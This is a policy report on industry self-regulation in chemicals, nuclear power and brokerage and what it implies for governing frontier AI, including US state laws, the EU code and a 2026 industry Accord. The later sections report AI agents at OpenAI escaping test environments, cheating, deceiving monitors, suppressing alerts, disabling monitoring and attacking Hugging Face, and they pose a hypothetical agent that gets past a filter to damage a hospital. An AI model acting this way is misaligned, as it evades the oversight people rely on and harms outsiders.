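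After Responsible Care began, companies outside the programme increased the rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, while members increased theirs by less than two. Members also improved more slowly when King and Lenox ranked plants against similar ones. But that result was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, and few companies joined or left. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may also have turned public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good, and those companies are a poor baseline for judging members.

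A company that expects to have trouble cutting pollution may join for the publicity. Its plants would then look worse than others even if membership changed nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect by using factors that make a company more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the cleanup does not make a Dow plant in Louisiana any cleaner.

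The published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. The working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, had results consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey do not help their colleagues in Louisiana learn to cut pollution. The size of the harm is therefore doubtful, but neither version of the study, nor King and Lenox's study, found that the programme made members cleaner on average.

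Members benefited in other ways. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, find that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry than before, and that this harm decreased once Responsible Care existed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, find that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Members gained this advantage over competitors outside the programme without having shown that they polluted less.

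### Why accidents may have fallen anyway

The same two economists got a much better result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that members had 69% fewer accidents than they would have had without the programme, with the predicted rate falling from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants. This estimate adjusts for companies' choice to join and for differences between members' plants and others. Before adjustment, members' plants had more accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 elsewhere, but they also tended to be larger and in more polluting lines of business.

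That estimate is shaky. It is significant only at the 10% level, so if the programme had no effect, a result at least this strong would still appear by chance up to one time in ten. The same method predicts that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the kinds the programme's codes were most likely to prevent. These can't both be right, because the second figure counts only some of the accidents in the first. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones, gives a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably reduced accidents in those years, but by much less than 69%.

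Membership could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because a company gains more from safety than from cutting pollution. An accident exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, while the government did not regulate some of the pollutants in its register. Safety can also improve when managers pay more attention to it, and workers have good reason to cooperate, whereas cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore argue that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, which changes what companies gain by keeping their promises.

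Later studies of accidents are less encouraging. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) used a similar method for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit from membership. Early members may have made the easy improvements first, or non-members may have caught up.

By then the association had tried to make the programme stricter. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 a public interest group called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. About one plant in ten answered them all. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, 25% of plants were willing and able to share the information. From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent body.

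Critics had wanted this reform, but researchers have found no clear effect from it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, used data on 1,136 plants to compare members' accidents with those of similar plants before and after certification began, and found no significant difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) finds no discernible effect on emissions, although an early draft had suggested that certification reduced pollution. One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, and a company can follow every procedure in the code and still choose a modest target for its emissions.

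### How nuclear operators police one another

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants. INPO doesn't publish its plant ratings, but it shows them to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so the head of a company with a badly rated plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

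King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Operators cooperated mainly because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each had reason to care how well the others ran theirs. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so they had less to lose by helping one another.

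INPO did not need the power to close a plant because it could go to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had that power and which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is mostly historical. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty for other concentrated industries. Federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement is due to INPO. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, consider industry bodies key to improving safety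 in nuclear power and aviation. They rely on expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, which make INPO's success plausible but cannot separate its effect from the regulator's.

### A brokers' body with the force of law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's oversight. Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Every American brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.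 A major revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months.

FINRA also inspects its members and can fine or suspend them, order them to repay customers, or permanently bar them from the business. A member can appeal to FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry so that firms don't simply judge themselves.

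Thomas gives no figures for how often FINRA uses these powers or how much fraud they prevent. As with INPO, membership is compulsory, so there are no similar firms outside to compare. The best-known evidence is of failures. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff ran a huge fraud from inside a brokerage firm, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas regards these reforms as a strength because a new body can copy them, but the scandals that led to them also show that formal powers did not stop insiders from cheating.

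Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly judged that the advantages of self-regulatory organisations outweigh the dangers of capture and protectionism. The SEC is hardly neutral, because FINRA, one such organisation, does work that the SEC would otherwise have to do. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is not far below the SEC's.

FINRA's budget averages a little over $400,000 for each of its more than 3,000 members, but that figure doesn't show what a small firm pays. Besides paying fees, a firm with five brokers has to keep records and supervise staff under the same body of rules as a firm with thousands, and much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the firm's size. Thomas concedes that the risk of large firms writing rules to entrench themselves is more serious for small family brokerages than it would be in AI. He doesn't try to measure how many small brokers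 have closed or never opened because of the rules.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's summary of research from the Tuck School of Business, names three features of effective programmes: an outside party that can put pressure on members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can change the rules. Responsible Care had the forum from the beginning and added outside checks in 2005, but it never had the backing of an outside body comparable to the nuclear regulator.

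| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Companies that choose to join the trade association | Every operator | Every brokerage firm, by law | Companies that choose to sign or join |
| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Fierce | Fierce |
| Who checks members | Themselves, then outside certifiers | INPO and staff from other plants | FINRA | Themselves and evaluators they choose |
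| What happens to a member that falls short | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible referral to the regulator | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar | Nothing under the Accord; some state laws apply |

Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, so they can more easily watch one another. But AI companies compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. A nuclear company lost little by teaching another to run reactors safely, whereas an AI developer that shares a safety technique may also reveal how its models work. FINRA's members compete fiercely too, and Thomas argues that compulsory rules solve this problem because no firm loses business by obeying a rule that binds everyone.

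So far, AI developers have had less to fear from one another's accidents. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Yet the break-ins of summer 2026 did not stop investors from buying $81 billion of Anthropic's shares that November. The break-ins did help bring six companies to the White House to sign the Accord, and a disaster that killed many people could unite AI developers as Three Mile Island united the nuclear operators.

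Insurance also does less to support self-regulation than it appears to. Thomas points out that private insurers cover a nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than they cover a single commercial aircraft for, and that the government provides further coverage. Insurers of computer networks failed for decades to reduce their customers' risks, and their recent success came mostly from requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurers might similarly get AI companies to close open internet connections in test environments, but they have little experience to help them price a danger that has never occurred.

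Responsible Care's mixed results suggest that an AI industry body would be best at reducing harms that can be traced to a developer. A developer whose agent breaks into another company can expect a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it has much the same reason to prevent break-ins as a chemical company has to prevent explosions. It has less reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to its model, such as a fraud that an anonymous user planned with the model's help. Outsiders could at least measure chemical pollution, because the law required every large plant to report it. A public register of AI incidents would give them similar data, although a developer can only report the incidents it detects.

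### Three designs for AI

Thomas wants Congress to create an AI agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of AI companies, and would have the final say over its rules and penalties. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. The forum could suspend a model released without them and fine the developer. If the forum failed to act, the agency could go to court.

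This design copies the most important parts of FINRA and would meet most of the conditions that Responsible Care lacked, but its penalties would be less credible than FINRA's. FINRA can bar one of 3,000 brokers with little effect on anyone else. Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and many businesses and government offices may depend on each of them, so the threat to shut one down would be hard to carry out. Suspending a new model before customers rely on it would be much easier.

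Ball, whose certification scheme offers members a liability shield, prefers several private bodies to one. Each developer could choose among them or join none. The bodies would oversee how the whole company works, including models it uses only internally, like the one that led the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI and wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

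Competition between bodies could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors. Ball includes safeguards against this. Thomas describes a version of the model in which a body can lose its licence over one member's safety failure, ending the legal protection of every member. This would use the law to recreate the fear of an accident that nuclear operators share. Thomas objects that the fear would be weak in a body with few members, because no member would lose much if the others left. The government might also hesitate to punish careful companies for a careless one's failure.

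Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, possibly because they had more use for its protection. Protection from lawsuits would likewise appeal most to the AI developers that expect the most lawsuits. This does no harm if the private body refuses to certify developers until they are careful enough, but a body that depends on members' fees will be tempted to admit them anyway.

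California's SB 813 began as a scheme of this kind. The enacted version dropped the liability shield and only sets up a state framework for verifying AI auditors, whom developers don't have to hire. McAllister distinguishes public endorsement of self-regulation, as with FINRA, from third-party verification, in which outsiders check companies on a government's behalf. SB 813 is a form of third-party verification. In April, Thomas criticised the pending bill for giving AI companies no direct part in setting standards. The final law partly addresses his criticism by putting engineers from competing companies on working groups.

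His other criticism, that a voluntary scheme cannot stop companies from competing on speed at the expense of safety, is even stronger now that the main reward for joining is gone. The chemical industry's experience with certificates is also discouraging, though Responsible Care belonged to the companies it covered, and California will oversee SB 813's verifiers. SB 813 may still be useful if another law later requires audits, because the state would already know who can do them.

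### Who would write the rules

Giving the Frontier Model Forum legal power would let its current members write the first rulebook. Under Thomas's plan, every member company would have a seat on the board, and staff on loan from the companies would help write the rules for audits. The board would also include outside directors approved by the agency. If there were 12 members and the AI body followed FINRA in requiring an independent majority, it would need at least 13 outside directors. It would be hard to find 13 people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that build them.

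Thomas accepts that a dozen powerful companies could dominate the body. Besides independent directors, he proposes strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. New companies and their investors could object to an unfair rule during public comment. Because the body would have so few members, the agency could watch each one far more closely than the SEC watches brokers. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on an agency with its own experts, and Thomas wants an industry body partly because the government struggles to hire such experts.

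He also argues that compliance costs will not keep newcomers out, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop. This is persuasive about fees and audits but less so about the content of the rules. A duty to monitor users, for example, would cost OpenAI little but could shut out many open-weight developers. Public comment helps only if the agency listens to these developers, and companies that do not exist yet cannot comment. The fast track for minor changes adds to the danger, because a new test could bind everyone before anyone outside the body had seen it. The agency could reduce that risk by limiting the fast track to changes that do not make compliance harder for companies without a board seat.

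## Whether voluntary measures delay binding law or prepare it

FINRA, an industry body, can punish brokers because Congress gave it legal authority. AI companies' pledges had no such authority behind them, and people disagree about whether they make a binding law more or less likely. The pledges may take the place of a law, or they may establish practices that a law later requires.

### What each view predicts

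If pledges delay law, as in the forestalling models, we would expect companies to promise most when a strict bill looks likely to pass. We would then expect legislators to cite the promises as a reason to wait, and companies to relax their commitments once the bill fails.

If voluntary commitments prepare the way for binding law, companies should adopt a practice first and legislatures should require it later. Companies that already follow the practice may support the law because it binds their rivals too. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, uses aviation as the model, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before federal regulators made them mandatory. He adds that legislators need evidence that a practice works before they require it.

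When a weak law passes, it is hard to tell whether voluntary measures prepared the way for it or held off a stricter one. A bill might require companies to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, hire an auditor and hold back dangerous models, when the leading companies already do the first two. If the legislature enacts only those two duties, the pledges may have given it something workable to enact, or they may have offered a mild alternative to a strict law. It helps to know what companies asked for, what reasons legislators gave and which provisions they dropped. Timing is weaker evidence, because one scare can prompt both pledges and bills, as the break-ins of summer 2026 did.

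### From the White House pledges to state laws

In October 2023, three months after the first White House pledges, President Biden issued an executive order that made parts of them mandatory. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government, share red-teaming results and describe how they protected the model's weights. The preparation view predicts this sequence. But a later president can revoke an executive order. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Trump rescinded this one soon after returning to office, and that Congress had taken little action although Biden's administration had asked it to develop policies.

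The threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the order. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024, also used it. The bill covered models above that threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an auditor every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

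Scott Wiener argued that his California bill, SB 1047, would require large companies to do the testing for catastrophic risks that they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the 2023 pledges but opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, and the legislature made several of them, dropping a proposed state regulator and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

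Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones just as dangerous. He did not argue that the pledges had made a law unnecessary, so the veto is poor evidence for the delay view. The companies' opposition is more informative. A company risks much less by promising to test its models when nobody can sue over a bad test, and signing such a promise evidently does not commit it to supporting a law with the same content.

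A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying it would formalise what leading companies already did. OpenAI proposed that California treat a company as compliant with state law if it had voluntarily signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

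SB 53 is the best American example of voluntary pledges preparing the way for a law. Anthropic piloted a safety framework in 2023, companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed. Developers still write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the new version with their reasons. In February 2026, less than two months after the act took effect, it therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The act may even encourage companies to promise less, since they now have to comply with whatever they write.

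SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow too. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law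 is still stricter than California's on incident reporting, since developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A comparable bill failed in Utah after the White House opposed it, and the failure had no obvious connection to voluntary pledges. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

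### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European Union passed a binding law first, then added a voluntary code of practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and leaves much of the detail to the code. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it or show in another way that they comply with the act.

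The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI draws heavily on company practice. Signatories must write a framework with risk thresholds, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

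Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can seek for one violation.

This code could not prevent a law that already existed, but companies could still try to soften it. An early draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess in detail. The final list has only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are closer to the risks that companies' own frameworks cover. The drafters may have wanted to focus on the gravest harms, or they may have adopted the industry's idea of safety.

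| Measure | What it took from company pledges or practice | What it lost | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Red teaming, protection of weights | Everything, when Trump rescinded it | No longer in force |
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocols, testing | A state regulator and some powers to sue before harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks | Yearly audits | In force since January 2026 |
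| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; higher fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Frameworks, thresholds, outside evaluation | Discrimination as a risk that all must assess in detail | Fines under the AI Act since August 2026 |

Both American states kept the duty to publish a framework but dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to hold back such models, so if legislatures simply copied what companies had promised, that duty should have been among the first to become law. An innocent explanation is also possible. A regulator can easily check whether a framework is on a website, whereas a ban on unreasonable risk requires somebody to judge the risk, and legislators may doubt that anyone can do that well.

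### September 2026

On 29 September 2026 a senator blocked an AI safety bill and six companies signed the Accord. The order of events does not support the conclusion that the Accord stopped the bill.

Pressure for a law had been growing all month. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the industry's urgent warnings with inaction in Washington. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text.

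Everett and Gold (2026) write in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut". That day Senator Rand Paul blocked a Republican bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and that he warned the mandate could apply to search engines and medical software.

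Supporters of regulation disagreed too. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, the Democratic senator Mark Warner declined to back the bill by Cruz and Klobuchar as a first step, because much of it concerned reports after an incident. In the same article, the Republican congressman Roger Williams gave a reason for waiting that does not depend on any voluntary pledge, saying that the government should start by letting the private sector compete and grow.

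*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said that no committee would act before the election. Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

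The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against legislating in haste and described AI as a race with China.

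The White House released the Accord's text after this exchange, so the text cannot have caused a deadlock that reporters had described before dawn. Cruz's reported reasons for objecting did not include it either. Senators might have known that a deal was coming and pushed less hard for legislation, though Roll Call quotes none who said so. Warner's bill would probably have failed that day without the Accord, since one objection was enough to block it and Cruz had several other reasons to object. The failed request also doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

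The evidence of substitution is better at the White House and in the House of Representatives. Roll Call reports that after lunch with the executives, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, and instead promoted the industry's statement of principles. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*, Trump said there had been widespread agreement on "self-regulation". Both men had opposed regulation before the Accord, so it probably did not change their minds, but it gave them a better answer to the question of what they would do about AI.

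Among the executives, Amodei, Musk and Altman had called for more time for safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to Mint. The Accord opens with Huang and Zuckerberg's principle. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, hoped the meeting would begin a process in which the industry worked out its own rules and state legislatures learned from them. This is close to the view that voluntary measures prepare binding law.

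If the Accord was meant to make a law less likely, the November election worked against that aim by giving Democrats both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so its prospects remain uncertain.

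The FRONTIER Act also complicates the idea that companies act first and legislators follow. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, introduced it in June 2026 with a requirement for independent audits, three months before the Accord's signatories promised to hire auditors. Their pledge was a milder version of a requirement already in the bill. This is what we would expect if voluntary measures delay binding law, although the break-ins in July gave companies their own reasons to bring in outsiders.

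### A federal law can weaken state ones

Federal preemption could undo some of the binding law that the pledges prepared. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of laws like SB 53. Trahan's revision would preempt only weaker state laws, but Lau and colleagues write that Obernolte has not yet agreed to it. A separate House draft would freeze state AI laws for three years, and Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators signed a letter against it.

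At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of eliminating them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Because both men wanted a national law, a company's support for one is little evidence of whether it wants stricter rules, unless the company also says what should happen to state laws.

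### Research on corporate influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on certain goals. They named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
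|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems get attention) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (control over what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The fear of weak rules fits the view that voluntary measures delay binding law better than it fits the theory that large companies want strict rules to keep rivals out. Ball also doubts that this theory describes the technology industry, and writes that large firms there have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers. The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 is consistent with that doubt. But the interviews record only what experts believe, so a channel that 15 people mention may have changed fewer laws than one that seven mention.

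Agenda-setting is also hard to distinguish from preparing a law. By developing safety frameworks that California later required, companies gave the state a workable idea and also steered it towards a rule they could accept. People who like SB 53 will call this preparation, while those who wanted the audits and the ban on risky releases will call it capture.

Studies of older regulation measure influence more directly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). That study analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies changed their final rules in the direction businesses wanted but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses may have submitted better evidence, so the result does not prove regulatory capture, but it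 suggests that a right to comment may not protect those who cannot afford experts.

Lobbying also needs a receptive government to succeed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps both industry interference and what it calls government complicity. In Utah, for example, the opposition that mattered was a written objection from the White House.

### How a promise can bind without a new law

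A pledge can gain legal force if a court treats it as a deceptive statement. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he alleges the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive because it developed and tested models that cheat, deceive monitors and attack outsiders. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

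Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

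In a deception case, the state compares what a company said with what it did. Under California's unfair competition law, it must show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, but it does not have to find a customer who lost money. A company's claim that its oversight is constant is easier to check against records than a claim that it takes safety seriously. OpenAI admitted before the suit that its monitoring had gaps, but the state still has to show that the company's public statements were likely to make people believe otherwise.

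California also claims in the suit that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers the public. This claim does not depend on a promise, so the state could bring it against a developer that had never made one. If the state wins on nuisance alone, the case will do little to establish that pledges are enforceable.

Deception law can discourage companies from making specific promises and from being candid, because what they publish can be cited against them. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Laws like SB 53 partly correct this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework even if it could be used against them.

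A pledge can also serve as evidence in a negligence case, in which an injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Wildeford relays van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's argument that existing law covers careless AI development. Courts often judge care by what similar companies do. If several developers adopt a precaution because they promised to, and experts come to regard it as good practice, an injured person can cite it as evidence that a developer who didn't adopt it was careless.

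Suppose five of six developers physically disconnect their test machines from the internet. The sixth relies on a software filter, and its agent gets past the filter and damages a hospital's systems. The hospital could cite the other five's practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if the sixth had never signed a pledge. Large companies' promises could set the standard for small ones without legislation. This would help incumbents if the precaution was expensive, though a court can also consider whether it was worth its cost.

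A company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them. OpenAI's point that every major lab faces the same challenge would therefore not be a complete defence to negligence.

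A more basic limit of negligence law is that it compensates people only after they have suffered harm and can trace it to a developer. The developer can also lose no more than it owns. Few companies could pay for a disaster large enough to count as severe under OpenAI's framework, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

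## Data on compliance costs, entry and market concentration

In theory, large firms gain when courts, legislatures or customers come to expect every developer to follow the leading companies' safety practices. Whether they gain in practice depends on who has to comply, how much compliance costs, and whether fewer companies then enter the market or survive. Based on most of the available figures, which are rough, compliance appears to cost far less than the computing power needed to compete at the frontier.

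### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, and that both laws classify a frontier developer as "large" only if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk is one-tenth as high and does not depend on revenue.

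| Measure | Computing operations used in training | Annual revenue | Who escapes some or all of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for "large" developers | Frontier developers with less revenue, though they must still report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Also accredited colleges doing academic research, and models with no link to New York |
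| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | No minimum | Developers of smaller models |
| The Accord | No minimum | No minimum | Every company that did not sign |

The Future of Privacy Forum is almost right in saying that neither state law is meant to apply to small developers. But according to an analysis by the California Legislature, any frontier developer must report critical incidents, so a start-up that spends investors' money on a very large model has at least this duty before it earns any revenue. Illinois's audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers.

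The European threshold is lower and can cover smaller companies. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros, which a well-funded start-up can afford, although only a handful of companies had developed such models by then. The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice exempts open-source developers unless their model poses a systemic risk, according to the think tank interface.

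These thresholds leave out most of the AI industry, including businesses that adapt somebody else's model, makers of small specialised models and nearly all university laboratories. Frontier safety rules place no direct legal duty on these developers, so if the rules are holding them back, the effect must be indirect.

### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, gives one of the more detailed estimates of compliance costs. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which the nonprofit considered the most demanding version then under negotiation. The estimate draws on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and the cost of similar duties in industries such as cars and medical devices.

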